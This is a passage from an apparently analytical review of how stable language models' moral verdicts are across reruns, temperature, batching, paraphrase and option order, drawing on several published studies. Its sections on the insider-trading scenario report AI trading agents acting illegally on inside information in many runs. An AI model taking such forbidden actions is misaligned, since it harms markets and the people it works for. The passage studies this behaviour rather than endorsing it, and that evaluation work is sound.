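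Later work supports part of that suggestion. Costa and colleagues interpret differences in robustness between model families as a sign that the later stages of training determine robustness, though companies also differ in many other ways. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) made a more direct comparison by testing five small models before and after those later stages. They sampled ten long answers to each dilemma at a temperature of 0.9 and asked for ten arguments in order of importance. From that order they inferred how highly the model ranked each of 301 values, such as honesty or privacy. The rankings correlated more strongly between samples after the later training.

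Nair and Wang also found higher correlations on everyday dilemmas than on public controversies such as crime and automation, and concluded that models' values are more stable in everyday cases. The difference could also come from the number of questions, since there were 1,360 everyday dilemmas but only 63 questions on public issues. A value's rank is an average over all the questions where it comes up. Averages over fewer questions are noisier, which lowers the correlation between samples even if single answers are equally stable. Because ranks are averages, a high correlation also doesn't mean that the answer to any one dilemma would stay the same.

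In their early report of contradictory advice from ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl couldn't tell whether wording or chance caused the contradictions. GPT-4o's replies to Himmelreich's trolley questions have since shown that chance alone can produce such contradictions, at least in that model, but they can't show what caused them in a different model in December 2022. The impression that such contradictions are typical has held up worst, since recent models usually repeat their verdicts on most of the questions in the studies above.

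### A few unstable questions

Very different patterns can produce the same average rate of disagreement. GPT-4.1's 3.9% rate over three runs would arise if every Reddit dilemma had a 1.3% chance of producing an unusual verdict on each run, so that everyone who asked for advice faced the same small risk. It would also arise if the verdict were as random as a fair coin toss on 5.2% of the dilemmas and never changed on the rest, because three tosses of a fair coin fail to agree 75% of the time. About one person in 19 would then get a random verdict, and the others would face no risk of an unusual one.

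The Reddit data suggest that models' disagreement with themselves is spread unevenly across dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded 40 dilemmas for producing three different verdicts in three runs. If each model's disagreement were spread equally over all 2,939 dilemmas, the expected number would be at most about 25, even if the unusual verdicts were divided as evenly as possible among the remaining four categories. A smaller group of highly unstable dilemmas would explain the excess. These dilemmas are also the ones whose verdicts are most likely to change after an edit. Ayyagari found a similar concentration in a different task, where changes in Gemini's judgments of chatbot answers occurred in roughly one comparison in eight.

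*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* offers an account of how this pattern could come about. The experiment measured a model's stance on a dilemma without asking for a choice. The model rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, and the difference between the ratings gave a stance $\theta$ between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning that both were equally acceptable. A curve then linked the stance to the probability of choosing the first course. Leaving out the effects of question format, the curve is

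$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/s}}$$

where $s$ sets how gradual the change from one choice to the other is. All the answers came from models running at a temperature of 1, yet the fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

With $s=0.03$, the model chooses the same course 99.9% of the time at a stance of 0.2. Two reruns rarely differ unless the ratings are nearly tied. At a stance of 0.02, they differ 45% of the time. This model would have a few very unstable dilemmas and many stable ones. With $s=0.95$, even a stance of 0.9 yields the same choice only 72% of the time, so nearly every dilemma would be unstable.

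Of the 18 dilemmas in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on three, while GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning turned off, was close to a tie on 17. It is therefore common for a model's answers to hardly vary on most questions, but this doesn't hold for every model.

The average also depends on which questions the experimenter includes. Adding easy questions would lower it without making any answer more reliable. In Madur's set, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios when reasoning was off. Suppose a model's verdict varied on seven scenarios, all among the 21 disputed ones. Its rate would be 7% overall but 33% on the disputed scenarios, which are probably the ones people would most want advice on.

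### Scores that mix reruns with other variation

Some published measures of consistency reflect changes in the instructions as well as reruns. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models to rate their agreement with nine statements about promoting the greater good, some about personal sacrifice and others about harming innocent people. Each model answered every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, at a temperature of 0.5, and reasoned before giving a rating from 1 to 7. Marraffini and colleagues scored the two groups of statements separately for each model and judged that 25 of the 30 resulting measurements showed a consistent moral preference.

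They chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram of the variances. The accepted measurements had standard deviations of up to 1.85 points, and the rejected ones started at 2.28. Picking ratings at random would give a standard deviation of 2.0, so the most variable accepted measurements varied nearly as much as random ratings would.

That spread also includes real differences between statements and any effect of the instructions. Some of the instructions reversed the scale, so that 7 meant strong disagreement. A model that answered "7" every time would appear to agree strongly under one version and disagree strongly under the other. Its variance would be very large even though its answers never changed between reruns of the same prompt. The figure of 25 out of 30 therefore doesn't measure how consistent models are across reruns.

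A reliability coefficient can mislead in another way. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chatbots rate the wrongness of 90 short descriptions of behaviour, in five rounds within five hours. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the descriptions, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Gemini's was only 0.05 for acts of disloyalty, compared with 0.60 for violations of sanctity.

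The coefficient falls when ratings vary more between rounds or when the descriptions receive similar ratings to one another, so a low value for disloyalty could reflect either. Oliver and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions each round, which changed the text before each question, so the rounds were not exact repeats. They report a temperature of zero, but they used the public chat websites, which don't normally let users set it.

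### Decisiveness in the fintech scenario

Libert and colleagues' measure of "decisiveness" looks closer to rerun consistency. In one of their simulated tasks, a model welcomes customers to a financial service, and a customer asks what the company does with personal data. The model has the answer, but its instructions favour sending a link to the privacy policy. The scenario has five levels of increasingly sensitive data, from names and email addresses to medical records. As in the chemical-plant task, each level had five paraphrases, each run 100 times. They tested nine models at a temperature of 0.7.

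For each level $j$, Libert and colleagues average the rate of disclosure over the five paraphrases to get $\bar p_j$. With $J$ levels, decisiveness is

$$D = 1 - \frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

The score is 1 if the model always does the same thing at a given level and 0 if the average rate is 50% at every level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information almost every time and scored 1.0. Kimi K2.6 withheld it 85% to 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20. A model with the same average rate at every level scores below 0.20 if that rate is between about 28% and 72%.

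Libert and colleagues' averages combine five different prompts, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that "the same prompt produces opposite verdicts roughly half the time." A model that always disclosed under three paraphrases and never under the other two would have an average rate of 60% and a decisiveness of 0.04, even though no single prompt ever produced opposite verdicts.

Their stability score, $S$, makes it possible to separate the two explanations. The total variance behind decisiveness is $(1-D)/4$. The variance between paraphrases is $0.24(1-S)^2$, which comes from undoing the steps that turned it into a score: squaring, multiplying by the maximum of 0.30, and multiplying by four fifths because the score divides by four rather than five. What remains is the within-wording variance:

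$$W = \frac{1-D}{4} - 0.24(1-S)^2$$

Two reruns of one exact prompt then differ with probability $2W$.

Libert and colleagues report a decisiveness of 0.15 and a stability of 0.59 for Llama 3.3 in this scenario. The total variance is 0.213, with 0.040 between paraphrases and 0.172 within them. About 81% of the variation therefore comes from rerunning the same prompt, and two such reruns give different verdicts 34% of the time. If the verdicts on a prompt were evenly split, reruns would differ 50% of the time, so the conclusion is right in substance for Llama but somewhat overstated.

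Llama's result may not hold for the other five models. If a model had the same decisiveness but a stability of 0.2, two reruns would differ only 12% of the time, and most of the variation would come from the paraphrases. Such a case is realistic because, at the middle level of this scenario, the spread across paraphrases was about ten times the sampling error of a single prompt for several of the nine models. Libert and colleagues could check each model with their existing data by computing $p(1-p)$ for each prompt from its 100 runs and then averaging, instead of averaging the rates first.

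## Why temperature and decoding rules are not just noise

Researchers sometimes treat the seed, the temperature and the decoding rule as the same kind of random noise. Larsen did so in *The Instability of Safety* (2026), which tested how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent each of 876 requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and counted a flip if the 20 replies didn't all fall into the same category (refusal, partial help or full help). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 27.3% of the requests.

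That figure mixes two kinds of change, which a formula from Hydari and Iqbal separates:

$$Y = D_\lambda(P, R)$$

Here $Y$ is the reply, $P$ is the network's next-token probabilities, and $D$ is the decoding procedure. $\lambda$ is the procedure's settings, such as temperature and top-p, and $R$ is the state of the random-number generator. Changing the temperature changes $\lambda$ and usually the probability of each verdict, while changing the seed changes $R$ but not those probabilities.

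At a fixed temperature, the average over many seeds approaches the model's verdict rate for that temperature, but an average over temperatures depends on which ones the experimenter chose. If a model answers "permissible" 95% of the time at $T=0.2$ and 60% of the time at $T=1$, the average is 77.5%, which is not the model's rate at either temperature.

In Larsen's data, with five seeds at each temperature, Llama's flip rate was 5.1% at $T=0$ and 23.6% at $T=1$. The pooled rate is higher than both, partly because a set of 20 replies is more likely to include a disagreement than a set of five.

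If temperature has no more moral bearing than a seed, that is a reason to test it in the same way as a typo or a change of order, by comparing the difference in the model's responses at two temperatures with the noise floor at each. Counting variation across temperatures as part of the floor raises the floor and can hide the effects of other changes.

### Insider trading at eleven temperatures

Libert and colleagues measured the effect of temperature in a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) in which an AI trading agent has inside information. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each and no top-p trimming.

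DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at $T=0$ and in 53.3% at $T=0.6$, then less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30% at $T=0.7$ and above, with more than half of the increase coming by $T=0.3$. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the law in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did. (The written results leave out the seventh model, Llama 3.3.)

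Chance can't explain the change in DeepSeek, because the difference is 48 percentage points and its standard error is about 3.2. The difference is also far larger than the 3 to 10 points by which repeated sets of runs varied at a fixed temperature. DeepSeek nearly always obeys the law at $T=0$ but breaks it about half the time at $T=0.6$, so an evaluator who tested at only one of these temperatures would have reached a conclusion that doesn't hold at the other.

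Three models never traded illegally, which suggests that temperature matters little when a model gives one choice almost all the probability. But Libert and colleagues caution that developers may have trained these models to recognise this scenario, which is a published test. The models' refusals may not carry over to other dilemmas.

### How temperature can reverse the usual verdict

When a model's first token is its verdict and only two verdicts are possible, temperature can't change which one is more common. In the earlier example, "permissible" stays more common than "wrong" at any temperature.

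A model that explains itself first can behave differently. Suppose a trading agent's argument can open in three ways. At $T=1$ it opens with the law 40% of the time, and the agent then never acts on the tip. It opens with the firm's losses 35% of the time and with the manager's expectations 25% of the time, and after either of these it always acts. Changing the temperature has the same effect as raising each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one:

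$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Setting $T=0.5$, for example, squares the three probabilities to give 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625. Dividing each by their total, 0.345, gives the third row of the table.

| Decoding | Opens with the law | Opens with the losses | Opens with the manager | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $T=0.1$ | 79% | 21% | 1% | 21% |
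| $T=0.5$ | 46% | 36% | 18% | 54% |
| $T=1$ | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% |
| $T=1$, top-p of 0.7 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 47% |

The most probable next token need not lead to the most probable verdict. The agent never acts under greedy decoding, although it acts in most runs at any temperature above about 0.38. Greedy decoding follows the law because it is the most probable single option, even though two similar options that lead the agent to act are more probable combined.

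Top-p can also reverse the majority. With a threshold of 0.7, it keeps only the first two openings, since their probabilities add up to 0.75. Without the third opening, the agent acts in fewer than half of its runs.

Temperature zero is therefore an unreliable way to find a model's most common verdict. If an experimenter used the greedy verdict as the reference for replies at $T=1$, the flip rate would be 60% even though the prompt had not changed. If the reference were instead the most common verdict at $T=1$, the flip rate would be 40%.

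The toy case reproduces DeepSeek's rise from near zero to about half, but not the decline above $T=0.6$. In real text, temperature affects every later token as well as the opening. Larsen found that full help with harmful requests was rarest at $T=1$ (3.0% of replies), and suggests that high temperatures may have made some replies too incoherent to be useful. A trading agent might likewise fail to place its order. Libert and colleagues don't report how the agents' arguments opened, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's verdicts depend on the opening. Sorting the transcripts by opening would help answer this.

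Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because refusals are more consistent at those temperatures. This makes sense if the deployed product runs at the same low temperature as the test. If it runs at a higher temperature, the test may measure a verdict that most users won't get.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so if nothing else varied, all 300 runs at temperature zero would end in the same choice and every violation rate would be 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's rate was instead 5.3%, or 16 of 300 runs. Mistral's rate was no higher than 76%, so at least 24% of its runs departed from its usual choice.

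Rounding is one likely cause. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A common explanation for the changing order is that a graphics processor splits a sum among many cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Horace He disputes this in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor gives the same result every time, to the last digit. The operations a language model uses to produce text generally have this property.

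The order changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches. For speed, the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Two people who send the same prompt a minute apart can therefore get slightly different logits. Software is "batch-invariant" if the result for one request doesn't depend on the size of the batch, and most software isn't.

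Thinking Machines tested the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were the same.

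The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran text through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of all steps. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. Batching also changed nothing when the model used 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computing time.

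Many models run in a coarser 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in the same number of steps. The gap between the top two logits occasionally shifted by more than 0.3. The first two openings in the toy case are only 0.13 logits apart, so a busy server could sometimes put the second one ahead, and the agent would then act on the tip even at temperature zero. Something similar may have happened in DeepSeek's 16 runs, though Libert and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

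A quick test can miss the effect of batching. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of all steps when the text was 256 tokens long. It never changed the gap at 512 tokens, because the software happened to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

### Flips under greedy decoding

Replies with different wording can still give the same verdict. All of the Feynman replies, for example, put the birthplace in the same city. Larsen's refusal data show how often the category of the answer changes. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the five seeds amount to five reruns of the same setup.

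| Model | Requests with a flip in five runs, $T=0$ | Requests with a flip in five runs, $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

If responses to each request fall into only two categories, the chance that two reruns differ is 40% to 53% of the chance that five runs do not all agree. At temperature zero, this gives roughly a 2% to 6% chance that two reruns differ.

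Some of the greedy flips came from the judge, another language model that sorted the replies into categories. Larsen ran this judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply five times, yet the judge put the identical replies into different categories for 9 of those requests. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips were therefore errors by the judge.

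The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips by itself. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 requests with identical replies, which suggests that it caused one or two of about 45 flips. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models, so it's unclear how much of Qwen3's 12.0%, the highest rate, came from the model rather than the judge.

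Even without the judge's errors, a noise floor measured at temperature zero would be too low for an experiment at $T=1$. Outputs at temperature zero vary mainly because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and ordinary sampling adds more variation at $T=1$.

Rounding also matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four models, with other requests in the same batch. The probabilities shifted most when they were between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all when they were close to 0 or 1. If such a shift lowered the probability of "permissible" from 0.73 to 0.72, a random draw of 0.725 would give "wrong" instead, even with the same seed.

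A seed doesn't guarantee the same reply from a hosted model, and a new seed draws from only approximately the same distribution. This is probably good enough for estimating a verdict rate, because small shifts in either direction tend to average out. These shifts matter more to someone trying to reproduce a particular reply.

### When the distribution changes without notice

A provider can also replace the distribution that replies are sampled from while all the user's settings stay the same. Himmelreich's two sets of trolley replies, both collected at OpenAI's default settings, appear to be an example.

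| Date | Replies | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 13.7% |
| 14 March 2026 | 100 | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% |

Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o answered Yes or No, which fell from 51% to 31% of replies. Among those replies, the share of Yes fell from 59% to 45%, but the 45% is based on only 31 replies, so the drop could be due to chance. The pattern fits a change in OpenAI's safety filters, one of the causes Himmelreich suspected.

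There may have been an earlier shift as well. Himmelreich was replicating an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had used the same prompt and the same version of GPT-4o. They got Yes in 41.5% of replies and refusals in only 1.7%.

OpenAI's system attaches a code, the "system fingerprint", to each reply to identify the server configuration that produced it. Himmelreich didn't record these codes, so they can't show whether the configuration changed. The drift could be detected only because the second session, which was meant to test new wordings, included the original prompt again. Otherwise, comparing the old replies with replies to the new wordings would have mixed the drift with the effect of the wording.

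### Which models let users set the temperature

An experimenter can't run a temperature sweep if the provider fixes the temperature, and several leading companies now do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens), and warns that some values cause an error. The guide doesn't list a seed among the sampling settings. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, the previous version, Fable 5.1, returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 let developers set either temperature or top-p, but not both at once.

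OpenAI's technical reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had requested a temperature of 0.1 posted the resulting error message, which stated that the model supports only the default value of 1.

A developer's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 is an exception when its reasoning is turned off. GPT-6 Astra may not offer that option, since EvoLink, which resells access to it, reports that its reasoning can't be turned off.

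Moonshot AI fixes both the temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6. Its other models have default temperatures of 0, 0.6 or 1, depending on the series. An experimenter who compares Moonshot's models at their defaults would therefore also be comparing temperatures.

These restrictions cast doubt on some published settings. GPT-5 is one of the three models that never broke the law in Libert and colleagues' temperature sweep. If they used OpenAI's service, it should have rejected every temperature except 1. Some intermediary services drop an unsupported setting without an error, in which case all eleven of GPT-5's data points would come from the same temperature. The paper doesn't say which service they used. Libert and colleagues also report running Kimi K2.6 at a temperature of 0.7 in their main experiment. Moonshot's service doesn't allow that setting, although another host might.

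According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that a developer sends, rather than returning an error. A temperature sweep on that model would therefore run normally and show no effect beyond sampling noise, and the experimenter could mistake this for robustness.

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can choose the temperature, decoding rule, seed and batch size. When a closed model's settings are fixed, reruns can measure how much its verdict varies for ordinary users, but they can't show whether the verdict would change at a different temperature.

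## How reruns compare with changes of wording, order and viewpoint

If a model's verdict changes more when the text looks more different, a new seed should change it least, followed by surface edits, changes of protocol, changes of viewpoint and new premises. Only studies that both rerun and edit the same moral cases can test that order. Of these studies, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment covers the most kinds of change.

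### Eleven edits to each dilemma

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the edited versions and kept it out of the judging because models may favour text they wrote themselves. Each of the 2,939 Reddit posts received three surface edits, six persuasion cues and two changes of viewpoint. A surface edit removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant one. A persuasion cue was a sentence meant to shift the blame. Three made the narrator look worse ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") and three better ("Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing"). To change the viewpoint, Gemini rewrote each post once as a first-person dilemma with no trace of Reddit and once as a third-person story about "the main person".

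The two people who checked 100 edited texts both passed 94 of them overall, but they agreed much less about which texts contained unintended changes. One flagged such changes in 19 texts and the other in 8. Their answers differed on 25 texts, so they flagged only one text in common.

Four models then judged the edited posts, giving 129,156 verdicts. The table compares the flip rates with the matched floor calculated earlier from three runs of each original post. The last three rows show protocol changes, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on a separate, smaller sample.

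| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (matched floor) | 1.3–2.6% | 2.1–4.1% | 3.3–6.5% | 4.5–8.9% | 2.8–5.5% |
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | 17.2% | 22.8% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 30% | 27% | 22.8% |
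| Instructions moved | 39% | 11% | 21% | 19% | 22.5% |
| Free-form answer | 47% | 53% | 69% | 51% | 55.0% |

The viewpoint edits flipped more than four times as many verdicts as reruns would. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts and first-person retellings flipped 21.3%. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed.

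The flip rate for persuasion cues is nearer the noise floor, but the direction of the flips shows that the cues had an effect. Among flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, 76% went towards blame after cues meant to hurt the narrator (1,931 of 2,532), compared with 60% after cues meant to help (1,404 of 2,342). Rerun noise would affect both sets alike, so it can't explain the gap.

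One of the cues meant to help had the opposite effect on average, as in the dilemma about the Earl Grey. Three of the four models originally found nobody at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend. The man's post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. When Gemini replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic" in its explanation. Across all eleven edits and four models, the verdict flipped 26 times out of 44, and 24 of those flips were from not blaming the man to blaming him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose this case as an illustration, and its verdicts are far less stable than most.

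### Changing how the question is put

In the standard protocol, the models gave a verdict and then a paragraph of explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three alternatives. In the first, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In the second, they moved the instructions to the system message, a separate text in which developers tell a model how to behave. In the third, the free-form version, they sent the post with no instructions, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the reply.

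The protocol rates in the table come from 100 unedited posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were spread evenly over four categories. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blame only the other party, and those verdicts are by far the most stable. The balanced sample has a smaller share of them, so it makes changing the protocol look more disruptive than it would be for typical posts.

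A larger protocol sample of 1,200 texts, also balanced, suggests how much balancing raises the rates. At least one of the alternative protocols changed the verdict in 40.5% of cases where the original verdict blamed only the other party, and in about 80% of the rest. Weighting these rates by how common the verdicts are in the full collection lowers the overall figure from 71% to about 58%. A similar reduction would put "explanation before verdict" and "instructions moved" at about 19% each. That is well above the floor, even if the floor for this sample is twice as high as for the full collection, but below the rate for viewpoint. The paper's conclusion that protocol outweighs every other factor therefore depends on the free-form answers.

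The free-form flip rate of 55% is partly classifier error. In a check on 59 replies using five categories, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human rater on only 47.5% of replies and with the other on 55.9%. Errors that frequent could produce most of a 55% flip rate by themselves, although the check deliberately included many ambiguous replies, and the two raters agreed with each other on only 67.8%. The classifier also labeled 40% of the checked replies "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. This affects the flip rate because 21% of the free-form answers to the unedited posts fell into that category, and nearly all of them would count as flips.

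Part of the effect is probably real, though. GPT-4.1-mini agreed well with people on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. The share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% in the standard protocol to 9.2% in free-form answers. People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot in their own words are likely to hear less criticism than the structured test suggests.

The protocol results also complicate the viewpoint results, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions along with the story. For original posts, they mentioned the Reddit forum in the prompt and offered its own labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For retold posts, they asked the model to analyse an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault". In one of their first-person examples, the edit shown changes "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying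 spousal love is conditional?", and at least three of the four models flipped. Some of the 24.3% may come from the new labels and instructions rather than the new viewpoint, and these data can't separate the two.

### Five paraphrases of one task

Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios while keeping every number and morally relevant fact. Besides the chemical plant and the financial service, they used a smart-home company whose support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. They tested nine models on each scenario at five levels of seriousness, in five paraphrases run 100 times each.

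For each model, the largest reported gap between paraphrases at any one level ranged from 46 percentage points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it exceeded 50 for eight of the nine models. For Claude, one paraphrase led to the action in almost every run and another in almost none. Each figure is the largest of 15 gaps. If the paraphrases made no difference and every rate were near 50%, a typical gap would be about 12 points and the largest of 15 about 20. Paraphrasing therefore changed every model's verdict rate by more than chance could plausibly explain.

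A full paraphrase changes many things at once, so Libert and colleagues also varied them separately in the insider-trading scenario. They changed the formatting, the wording of the messages, the names of the software tools, and the names of the AI agent, its manager, the company and the stock. They ran each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.3's rate of illegal trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% across the versions. The range was 71 points for Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 and 49 for Qwen3. Rewording the messages and renaming the tools had the largest effects on Mistral's rate, changing it by 55 to 61 points.

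Repeated sets of 300 identical runs varied by only 3 to 10 points. The range across many versions should be somewhat wider than the range across six sets, but even 40 sets of identical runs would typically span only about 12 points. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in any version, so they provide no evidence about the ranking.

### Labels and order of the options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, made much smaller changes. They used dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, in which the model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In one version they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)". In others they swapped the two scenarios, added separators such as "###", or turned an instruction into a question.

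They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 but didn't report a noise floor. Their data give a rough upper limit on it. A harmless edit should flip at least about as many answers as a rerun, so each model's smallest flip rate should be no lower than its noise floor.

| Model | Smallest rate for any change | Options relabelled | Scenarios swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
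| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 38.3% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 36.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 19.8% | 19.3% |

The rate of changed answers under relabelling exceeds the limit for every model, by 8 to 39 points. Sampling noise cannot explain Mistral's 78.2%, since two draws from one distribution over two options differ at most half the time. Mistral strongly preferred one label and mostly kept choosing it when the scenarios swapped places.

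Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, gave the same answer under all 16 prompts in only 12.6% of cases. Random sampling could also have changed the answer on any of those prompts. If reruns differed 10.9% of the time and the noise were spread evenly across cases, only about 39% of cases would get the same answer all 16 times from an identical prompt. Noise could account for much of the inconsistency, but not all of it.

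These models are old and mostly small, but the order of options also matters for newer ones. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, choose the worse of two moral violations. They read the probabilities of the first token directly, which removes sampling noise. They derived a ranking of seven moral principles from the choices, then reversed the order of each pair and derived the ranking again. In 26 of 30 sets, the ranking changed or the choices broke the rules of a consistent ranking in a different way. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six sets.

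That is a strict test, because a ranking of seven principles rests on 21 comparisons and fails if just two nearly tied neighbours swap places. But some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, the kind of violation ranked worst became the second least bad. Wasson and colleagues point out that people's moral choices also depend on order.

Other studies find only small effects. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, each with ten possible answers, and judged the influence of position negligible. But it pooled the models' results, which can hide opposite biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, both Gemini models leaned towards the first option in the main yes-or-no test, while every sizeable effect in a Claude model was towards the last. Even in the pooled results of *CCD-Bench*, some answers were listed first in about 15.5% of the cases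 where they were chosen, compared with an expected 10%.

Before challenging the models' answers, Huang and Zhang found an average preference of only 2.1 points for the first option. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, all 33 answers were identical, even though 12 of them came from prompts with the options reversed. When a model's answer is that settled, changing the seed or the order of the options makes no difference.

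### Where reruns matter as much or more

Reruns can rival trivial edits, as they may for DeepSeek V3. They can also account for most of the variation in verdicts even when wording has a large effect on the rate. Libert and colleagues measured the effects in the insider-trading scenario with Cramér's V. It is 0 if illegal trades are equally common in every version and 1 if the version fully determines the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with equally many runs of each version, its square is the between-wording share of the total variance:

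$$V^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w(p_w)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

For the four models that ever broke the law, the average $V$ was 0.11 to 0.16 for the names of the stock, tools, agent and manager; 0.20 to 0.25 for the company name and the formatting; and just over 0.53 for wording. Squaring $V$ roughly estimates the share of variation each change explains, which is about 1% to 3%, 4% to 6%, and 28% respectively. By this estimate, more than 70% of the variation among the reworded versions came from identical runs giving different outcomes.

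Suppose one wording leads to illegal trading in 25% of runs and another in 75%. Differences between reruns of the same wording still account for three quarters of the variance. Two runs of the same wording have different outcomes 37.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for two runs of different wordings.

Llama 3.3 is a real example of this. In the financial-service scenario, runs of two different paraphrases would differ about 45% of the time, compared with the 34% calculated earlier for two runs of the same paraphrase. Changing the paraphrase increases disagreement, but most of it would occur with a rerun alone.

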